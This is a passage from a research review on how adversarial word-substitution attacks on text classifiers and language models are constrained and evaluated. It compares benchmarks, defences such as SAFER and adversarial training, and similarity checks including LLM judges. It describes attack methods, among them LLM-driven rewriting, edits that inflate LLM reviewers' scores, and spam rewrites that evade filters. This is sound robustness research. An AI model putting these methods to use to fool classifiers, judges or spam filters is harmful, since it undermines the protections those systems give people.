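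Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints are too strict for meaningful research on search methods. This is a fair complaint about the benchmark, but it does not show that looser limits produce valid adversarial examples. The researchers collected no human ratings, and without constraints the random rule replaced about half the words in a review on average. Raters had already found that TextFooler's limits allowed too many changes of meaning. If few candidates preserve the meaning, comparing search methods on valid rewrites may show little difference between them.

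### Settings in defence benchmarks

The restrictions also affect comparisons of defences. Before comparing defences against word-level attacks, Li and colleagues varied the number of candidate replacements per word and the share of words an attack may change, while holding the other restrictions fixed. They used five greedy attacks on a BERT classifier.

On AG News, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell as the candidate lists grew, but very little beyond 50 candidates, so Li and colleagues set the limit at 50. They chose the caps on changed words in the same way. Both limits therefore mark where further freedom hardly helps the attacker, which isn't necessarily where rewrites stop preserving meaning. Li and colleagues warn that longer lists produce worse rewrites. The benchmark's numbers are comparable with one another, but they may all understate how robust the classifiers are to faithful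 rewrites.

The benchmark also limits queries to 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 for an average news item. It leaves out the genetic and particle swarm attacks, which were slow and did poorly under this limit, so a defence that does well in the benchmark has been tested only against greedy searches.

Some defences depend on having the attacker's list of candidate words. SAFER averages a model's predictions over versions of the text with random synonym swaps. DNE and ASCC train the model to handle any point in the region spanned by the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. Earlier tests had often given such defences the same synonyms as the attacker. Li and colleagues tested them with and without the attacker's synonyms, and the table gives accuracy on AG News under TextFooler.

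| Defence | Different synonyms from the attacker's | Same synonyms as the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

An undefended BERT classifier scored 19.1%, and one trained on extra adversarial examples scored 38.6%. All three defences beat the classifier trained on adversarial examples when they had the attacker's synonyms, but fell behind it when they didn't. Li and colleagues recommend assuming that defenders don't know the attacker's synonym list, since they can't control which synonyms an attacker will use. The same problem limits certified defences, which mathematically guarantee robustness. A guarantee for a particular list of synonyms doesn't cover replacements from outside that list.

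### Training on good and bad rewrites

Researchers often try to make a model more robust by adding successful rewrites to its training data, a method called adversarial training. Each rewrite keeps the original text's label, so a rewrite that reverses the opinion teaches the model a wrong answer.

Morris and colleagues tested whether stricter restrictions make rewrites more useful as training data. They ran both attacks on the 9,595 reviews in the MR training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 rewrites and the adjusted attack produced 825. They added each set to a copy of the original data, trained BERT classifiers for ten epochs (passes through the data) and averaged the results of five runs. TextFooler's rewrites lowered accuracy on ordinary test reviews, though not by much, while the adjusted attack's rewrites raised it slightly.

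The difference may be due to the quality of the rewrites or to their number. TextFooler's rewrites made up about 43% of its enlarged training set, compared with 8% for the adjusted attack. A fairer test would have included 825 randomly chosen TextFooler rewrites.

Morris and colleagues attacked the new classifiers and found that training on either set of rewrites had made no significant difference to robustness. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit, but Jin and colleagues had reported one. Morris and colleagues' results varied considerably between runs, and they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model per dataset and seen an increase by chance.

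Chance is a less convincing explanation for the result in the later benchmark by Li and colleagues. Adding adversarial examples to the training data raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 38.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. That experiment used longer texts and different restrictions, and either could have affected the result. So there is modest evidence that training on poor rewrites lowers accuracy on ordinary texts, but no clear evidence that training on better ones makes a model more robust.

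### What a paper needs to report

Papers on defences still commonly report accuracy under a list of named attacks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses attacks from two software packages, TextAttack and OpenAttack, and *S-GBT* (2026) uses attacks from OpenAttack alone.

Versions of the same attack can have different restrictions, as the differing sentence-similarity limits for BAE and BERT-Attack showed. The TextFooler paper gives a word-similarity cut-off of 0.7, but TextAttack uses 0.5 because its developers found that value in the released code. OpenAttack adapted its version of BAE from BERT-Attack's code. TextAttack's documentation therefore recommends against comparing its ready-made attacks directly.

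For others to compare a success rate with their own, a paper needs to state:

- which words the attack may change, including the stop-word list and any cap on changes;
- where replacements come from, how many the attack considers per word and how it filters them;
- how it measures distance, including the encoder, the scale, the threshold, the length of text compared, the reference text and the treatment of short texts;
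- whether the distance check runs during the search or afterwards;
- the search method and the limit on queries;
- the victim model, the dataset and the software version;
- which inputs count towards the percentage.

Accuracy under attack depends on which texts are counted. *S-GBT* computes it only on texts that the model already classified correctly. Li and colleagues use random test texts, so the model's ordinary mistakes also lower the score. If a model classifies 70% of texts correctly and an attack fools it on 40% of those, its accuracy under attack is 60% by the first method and 42% by the second.

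To show that one attack is better than another, researchers also have to run both under the same restrictions. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) makes this comparison for an attack that uses a fine-tuned model. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the new attack succeeded 85.5% of the time with an average of 48 queries, while an established type of attack succeeded 67.7% of the time with 52. Looser constraints or a larger query budget can't explain that gap, although the attacks may still differ in how they generate candidates.

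## What can replace or supplement the embedding distance?

Some proposals exclude bad replacements from the allowed set, so the distance check matters less. Others replace the usual sentence encoder with a different kind of model. A few require only that the correct label or the attacker's purpose stays the same, rather than the whole meaning.

### Matching the sense first

An attack can identify which sense a word has in its sentence and then accept only synonyms for that sense. The Lesk algorithm, a simple way to identify the sense, picks the one whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence.

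*Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives an example of a rewrite that such a check should prevent. TextFooler changed a sentence about a customer importing cables "from the us and china" into one about yarn "from the us and porcelain". "Porcelain" is a synonym for "china" only when "china" means crockery.

Sense matching leaves an attack with very few replacement words. Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 matched-sense synonyms among a word's 30 counter-fitted neighbours. If an attack may change ten words in a review, a perfect sense filter on such lists would leave about two replacements, and so only three possible rewrites. Taking synonyms from WordNet would give more, but WordNet has only one for "recommend" in the sense a film review needs.

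The filter also depends on the program that identifies each word's sense. If the program picks the wrong sense, the filter leaves only synonyms for that wrong sense. And because the filter checks one word at a time, it can't detect small shifts in meaning that add up across a text. It can therefore supplement a distance check but can't replace it.

### Encoders trained to notice small edits

Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) designed *DiffCSE* to make sentence embeddings sensitive to small edits. During training, a masked language model replaces some words in a sentence. A second network receives the edited sentence and the embedding of the original, and is trained to identify the replaced words. This trains the encoder to store enough detail in the embedding to reveal the edits.

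The drawback for an attack is that the training task counts every replaced word as a change, even when the replacement is a good synonym. An encoder could become more sensitive to replacing "perfect" with either "spotless" or "awful" without getting better at telling which one preserves the meaning.

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) trained an encoder on labelled data for use in attacks. They found that up to 70% of the rewrites from existing attacks should be discarded because the meaning had changed. When they counted only rewrites that kept the meaning, attacks with their encoder succeeded 1.2 to 5.1 times as often as attacks with other encoders. This comparison is more relevant evidence than a score on a general similarity test. But an encoder trained on labels learns the distinctions those labels require and may miss others.

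### Entailment in both directions

If two sentences mean the same thing, each should follow from the other. An attack could therefore run an entailment model in both directions and accept a rewrite only if the model predicts "entailment" each time.

Checking that the rewrite also entails the original matters because many bad rewrites follow from the original but lose information. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is playing an instrument", but the reverse isn't true. BERT-Attack's change from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies" has the opposite problem, since the original doesn't entail the rewrite. Cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first, so it can't show which statement is stronger.

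There is some evidence that entailment models are reliable when they are confident. *Sentence Smith* used one to select altered sentences that contradicted the original, and human annotators agreed that nearly all of them differed in meaning. This result doesn't show how many changes in meaning the model missed.

A two-way check can also be too strict. "Perfect performance" implies "excellent performance", but not the reverse, so the check would reject a rewrite that swaps one for the other, even though the review is clearly still positive.

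A more serious problem is that word-level attacks often target entailment models themselves. TextFooler fooled BERT entailment classifiers on about 95% of inputs. In an even simpler case from *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a classifier changed its answer from entailment to neutral when the letter "g" replaced the full stop after "people". A check built on that classifier would reject a harmless typo, and an attack that tries many rewrites would probably also find harmful ones that the check accepts. Using a stronger entailment model than the victim should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it.

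### Rules drawn from bad rewrites

Tonni and colleagues started from rewrites that people disliked and looked for features to ban. Readers on Mechanical Turk compared 1,800 customer reviews with TextFooler's rewrites and rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average was 2.82. Tonni and colleagues then examined three kinds of change that looked odd:

| Kind of change | Rewrites affected | Average rating |
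|---|---|---|
| Altered name | 100 | 3.12 |
| Form of a word that doesn't fit | 598 | 2.84 |
| Word from another language | 22 | 2.78 |

Only altered names had a statistically significant link with worse ratings. The three kinds together explained about 0.4% of the variation in ratings, so most of readers' dislike had other causes.

The researchers nevertheless added a rule against each kind. One rule rejects changes to the names of people, places and organisations. Another rejects a replacement whose grammatical form doesn't match any form of the original word. The last rejects words that a language detector doesn't recognise as English. They applied the rules to the 449 reviews whose rewrites had scored 4 or 5, and collected new ratings. Scores improved for 247 of these reviews, and the average for the full set fell to 2.54.

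That fall overstates the benefit. The full set includes the new rewrite only where it scored better than the old one, so the average could not have risen. Some scores would also have improved by chance, because most of the original pairs had a single rater and raters often disagreed. On 300 pairs with three raters each, all three gave the same score only 7% of the time. A rewrite that one person rated 5 may well get a 3 from the next person, even unchanged. Rating the old rewrites a second time would have shown how much of the improvement came from the rules.

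### Language models as writers and judges

A large language model can suggest single replacements, as in LLM-Attack, or rewrite a whole text. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, use language models both to write the rewrites and to check them. Their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, gives one model several jobs:

1. Explain why the victim model gave the text its label.
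2. Turn the explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
3. Rewrite the text according to the instructions.
4. Score the similarity of the rewrite to the original from 1 to 10.

If the label stays the same or the score is too low, the attack feeds this result back and tries again, for up to eight rounds. The minimum score is 7 when GPT-4o is the judge and 6 when Llama-3-70B is. Llama gave dissimilar pairs a 1 or 2 and similar pairs a 6 or more, but never gave a 3, 4 or 5. Its scores therefore work much like a yes-or-no answer, since any minimum from 3 to 6 would accept the same rewrites.

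Sultana and colleagues prefer an LLM judge to an embedding partly because embedding-based measures rated two opposite sentences about a project as similar, while the judge did not. One sentence calls the project a total success that beat expectations, and the other calls it a total failure that didn't meet them. USE gives the pair a similarity of 0.82 and BERTScore gives 0.96, while GPT-4o gives a 1, the lowest possible score on its scale.

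The judge also accepts rewrites that USE places far from the original. The table shows average scores for the rewrites in each task.

| Task | USE, GPT-4o attack | Judge, GPT-4o attack | USE, Llama attack | Judge, Llama attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 0.50 | 7.7 | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| Hate speech | 0.52 | 8.6 | 0.10 | 7.7 |
| Toxic comments | 0.46 | 7.6 | 0.27 | 7.7 |
| Fake news | 0.65 | 8.3 | 0.69 | 8.0 |

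All of these USE averages are well below TextFooler's limit of 0.878. The judge may be accepting faithful paraphrases that USE scores too low, or it may be accepting rewrites that change the meaning.

At least some of Llama's high scores were too generous. Sultana and colleagues inspected rewrites manually and found that a simpler version of the attack often produced short messages containing only fragments of the original, which Llama still scored highly. In the fake news task, the attack sometimes produced fictional scenarios that also received high scores. Rewrites of hateful and toxic texts tended to be milder than the originals.

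One of the toxic comments swears repeatedly at a Wikipedia editor. The model's own instructions for the rewrite were to remove any aggressive, profane or derogatory language so that the comment no longer seemed toxic. The rewrite is a complaint about "questionable" actions and contains no insults, so a classifier that labels it non-toxic is arguably right. All of the successful hate speech rewrites also fooled a separate hate speech classifier that was not used in the attack. This could be because the attack is powerful or because the texts were no longer hateful.

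### How often do judges agree with people?

Sultana and colleagues don't report a comparison between the judge's scores and independent human ratings, but *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) includes such a comparison. Its victim models receive a picture and a question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert, and mark the matching part of the picture. The attack paraphrases the question so that the model marks the wrong area.

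To decide whether a paraphrase is valid, they have the language model Qwen3-32B score it from 1 to 5 and accept only a 5. They also reject paraphrases that change capital letters or final punctuation, and require a cosine similarity of at least 0.825 between embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They compare several versions of this check with human labels on 310 pairs, measuring precision (the share of accepted paraphrases that the annotators also accepted) and recall (the share of valid paraphrases that the check accepted).

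| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, simple yes-or-no prompt | 0.480 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt, score of 5 | 0.530 | 0.946 |
| Qwen3, detailed prompt, score of 5, both filters | 0.671 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, simple prompt, both filters | 0.798 | 0.604 |

The recall figures imply that annotators accepted about 111 of the 310 pairs, so accepting every pair would have given a precision of 0.36. Even with the detailed prompt, Qwen3 on its own accepted roughly 105 valid paraphrases and 93 invalid ones. Adding the filters removed about half of the invalid ones and about 11 valid ones.

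Part of that gain comes from the embedding distance rather than the judge. Language models used as judges accepted some vague or wordy paraphrases, such as a description of "the sauce" as a component that is neither the main ingredient nor the garnish. An embedding places such a text far from the original, so a cosine limit can reject it. The two checks are useful together because the judge can also catch a reversed meaning that the embedding misses.

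Zinkovich and colleagues describe the agreement between the check they adopted and people as strong, but a third of the paraphrases it accepts are invalid. On one dataset, their attack reduced the accuracy of the model LISA-7B by at least 5% on 48.7% of questions. If a third of those paraphrases were invalid, the true figure would be nearer 33%. It could be lower still, because the evaluation keeps the accepted paraphrase that reduces accuracy the most, and changing the meaning is an easy way to reduce accuracy.

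### Does a judge only move the problem?

Morris's second-order examples can arise whenever a learned model decides what counts as similar, so they can still arise when a language-model judge replaces USE, though the problem may be smaller. A judge that recognises negation and antonyms avoids the errors that matter most for one-word swaps. The remaining errors involve omissions, additions and changes of tone, which matter more when an attack rewrites whole texts.

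As with an encoder, an attack that tries many rewrites is more likely to find one that the judge wrongly accepts. In Dynamic Deceptor, the attacker also learns after each round whether the rewrite met the similarity requirement, so later attempts can be better than random guesses.

People can also attack scoring models directly. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models review scientific papers, then edited the papers with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and three other attacks. Depending on the attack and the model, the edits raised the total score by at least one point for 71% to 92% of the papers. Some of that rise may be chance, because each search tried dozens of edits and kept the best result. Still, these models scored texts numerically, much as a similarity judge does, so small edits may be able to inflate a judge's scores too.

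Human checks are therefore still needed, but they don't have to cover every rewrite. Researchers can have people label a few hundred pairs, as Zinkovich and colleagues did, and report the judge's precision alongside the success rate. The sample should come from the rewrites the attack selects in the end, since those are the most likely to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### What recent attacks report

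Despite these alternatives, attacks from 2025 and 2026 still often rely on the older scores. Chen and colleagues' RL-ATTACK uses reinforcement learning to train a model that proposes replacements, with this reward:

r = α · (drop in the victim's confidence) + (1 − α) · (USE similarity).

The number α sets the balance between fooling the victim and staying close to the original. The final setting is α = 1, which gives USE similarity no weight. The attack instead changes at most three tokens per text, and USE similarity is reported afterwards as the measure of preserved meaning.

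On SNLI, Chen and colleagues' RL-ATTACK reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.0%, with an average Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) similarity of 0.65. TextFooler reduced it to 4.0%, with a similarity of 0.45. RL-ATTACK altered 5.1% of tokens and TextFooler 18.5%, which supports the claim that RL-ATTACK makes smaller changes. These results don't show that the changes preserve meaning, because changing three tokens is more than enough to reverse the meaning of a short hypothesis. Chen and colleagues also report USE similarity for attacks on generative models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and acknowledge that the attack has no explicit grammar constraint.

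The Bangla benchmark *destroR* relies on LaBSE similarity and tests its attacks on BERT-type classifiers rather than large language models. Ahmed and colleagues call the attacks "meaning-preserving by construction", but they also state that they have not yet had people check whether the rewrites keep their meaning or their label. After the classifiers had extra training on adversarial examples, BAE still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the paraphrase attack. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to their paraphrase attack's stricter meaning requirements, but without human ratings we can't tell how many of BAE's successes were real classifier errors.

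Lin and colleagues also use BERTScore to compare reviews written by language models with reviews written by people. In their baseline comparison of human reviews, two reviews of the same paper had an average BERTScore of 0.840, and two reviews of different papers had 0.847. ROUGE-1, a simple count of shared words, separated the two groups easily, with 0.41 for the same paper and 0.22 for different papers. They suggest that BERTScore picks up the standard language of reviewing. If so, it could also give a high score to an edited paper that kept its style but changed its claims. Lin and colleagues' user study on the attacked papers tested whether readers could spot the edits, but did not test whether the edits changed the meaning.

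### Keeping the correct label instead

The limit on distance is there to justify the assumption that both texts have the same correct label. But we could check the label directly. Let y(x̃) be the label that careful readers give the rewrite. The victim model has made an error if

F(x̃) ≠ y(x̃).

This test no longer requires the rewrite to mean the same as the original. Changing "Paris" to "Rome" in a film review is acceptable as long as readers agree on the sentiment. The test would even allow a rewrite that reverses the sentiment, since the model would then have to match the new label.

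The task is also easier for readers, who label one text at a time and don't have to decide how much change in meaning is too much. Mozes and colleagues used this kind of test, asking people to rate the sentiment of rewritten reviews, and TextFooler did far better on it than on questions about meaning.

This test is hard to automate during a search, because a program that could reliably supply the label y(x̃) would be a better classifier than the victim. If the victim is small, a much stronger model may be available to label the rewrites, but this isn't an option when testing the strongest models. Each task also needs its own labels, whereas one sentence encoder can be used for all tasks.

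When a model answers in free text, a person or program has to judge the meaning of its answers as well as the meaning of the rewrites. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, point out that a language model asked to choose from a list containing "Joy" may answer "Happy". If an attack changes the answer from "Joy" to "Happy", the label is different but the model has made no real mistake.

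For some tasks, requiring edits to keep the correct label is too weak. Tonni and colleagues attacked a classifier that guesses whether a man or a woman wrote a review. No edit can change who wrote the original, so even a string of random words would keep the correct label. But a person who wants to hide their gender still wants the review to make sense, so the edits must also preserve its meaning.

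### Attackers who don't need to hide

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) go further in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, arguing that security research has borrowed requirements from other uses of adversarial examples and neglected what real attackers want. They recommend testing attacks on tasks such as spam and misinformation detection, and judging them by whether they achieve the attacker's goal. A spammer, for example, needs the reader to understand the offer and respond to it. Clumsy wording may not matter, and the reader never sees the original message.

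In one of Sultana and colleagues' examples, the original spam message announces important customer service news from a company and asks the reader to call a number. The rewrite says that billing changes may affect the reader's monthly subscription, which the original never mentions, and politely asks them to call the same number. The USE similarity is only 0.29, and the meaning has changed by any ordinary standard, but the rewrite still serves the spammer's purpose of getting the reader to call. An evaluation that discarded this rewrite would underestimate the threat to a spam filter.

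The drawback of this approach is that a successful attack doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake by the model. If the model classifies a text correctly but fails on a faithful paraphrase, the error must come from its sensitivity to wording. But careful people might also take the billing message for a real notice, in which case the text doesn't contain enough information to identify it as spam.

The remedy also differs. Adding faithful paraphrases to the training data can teach a filter to ignore irrelevant changes in wording, but adding the billing message with the label "spam" might teach it to block real billing notices. A list of spammers' phone numbers would stop the message without that risk.
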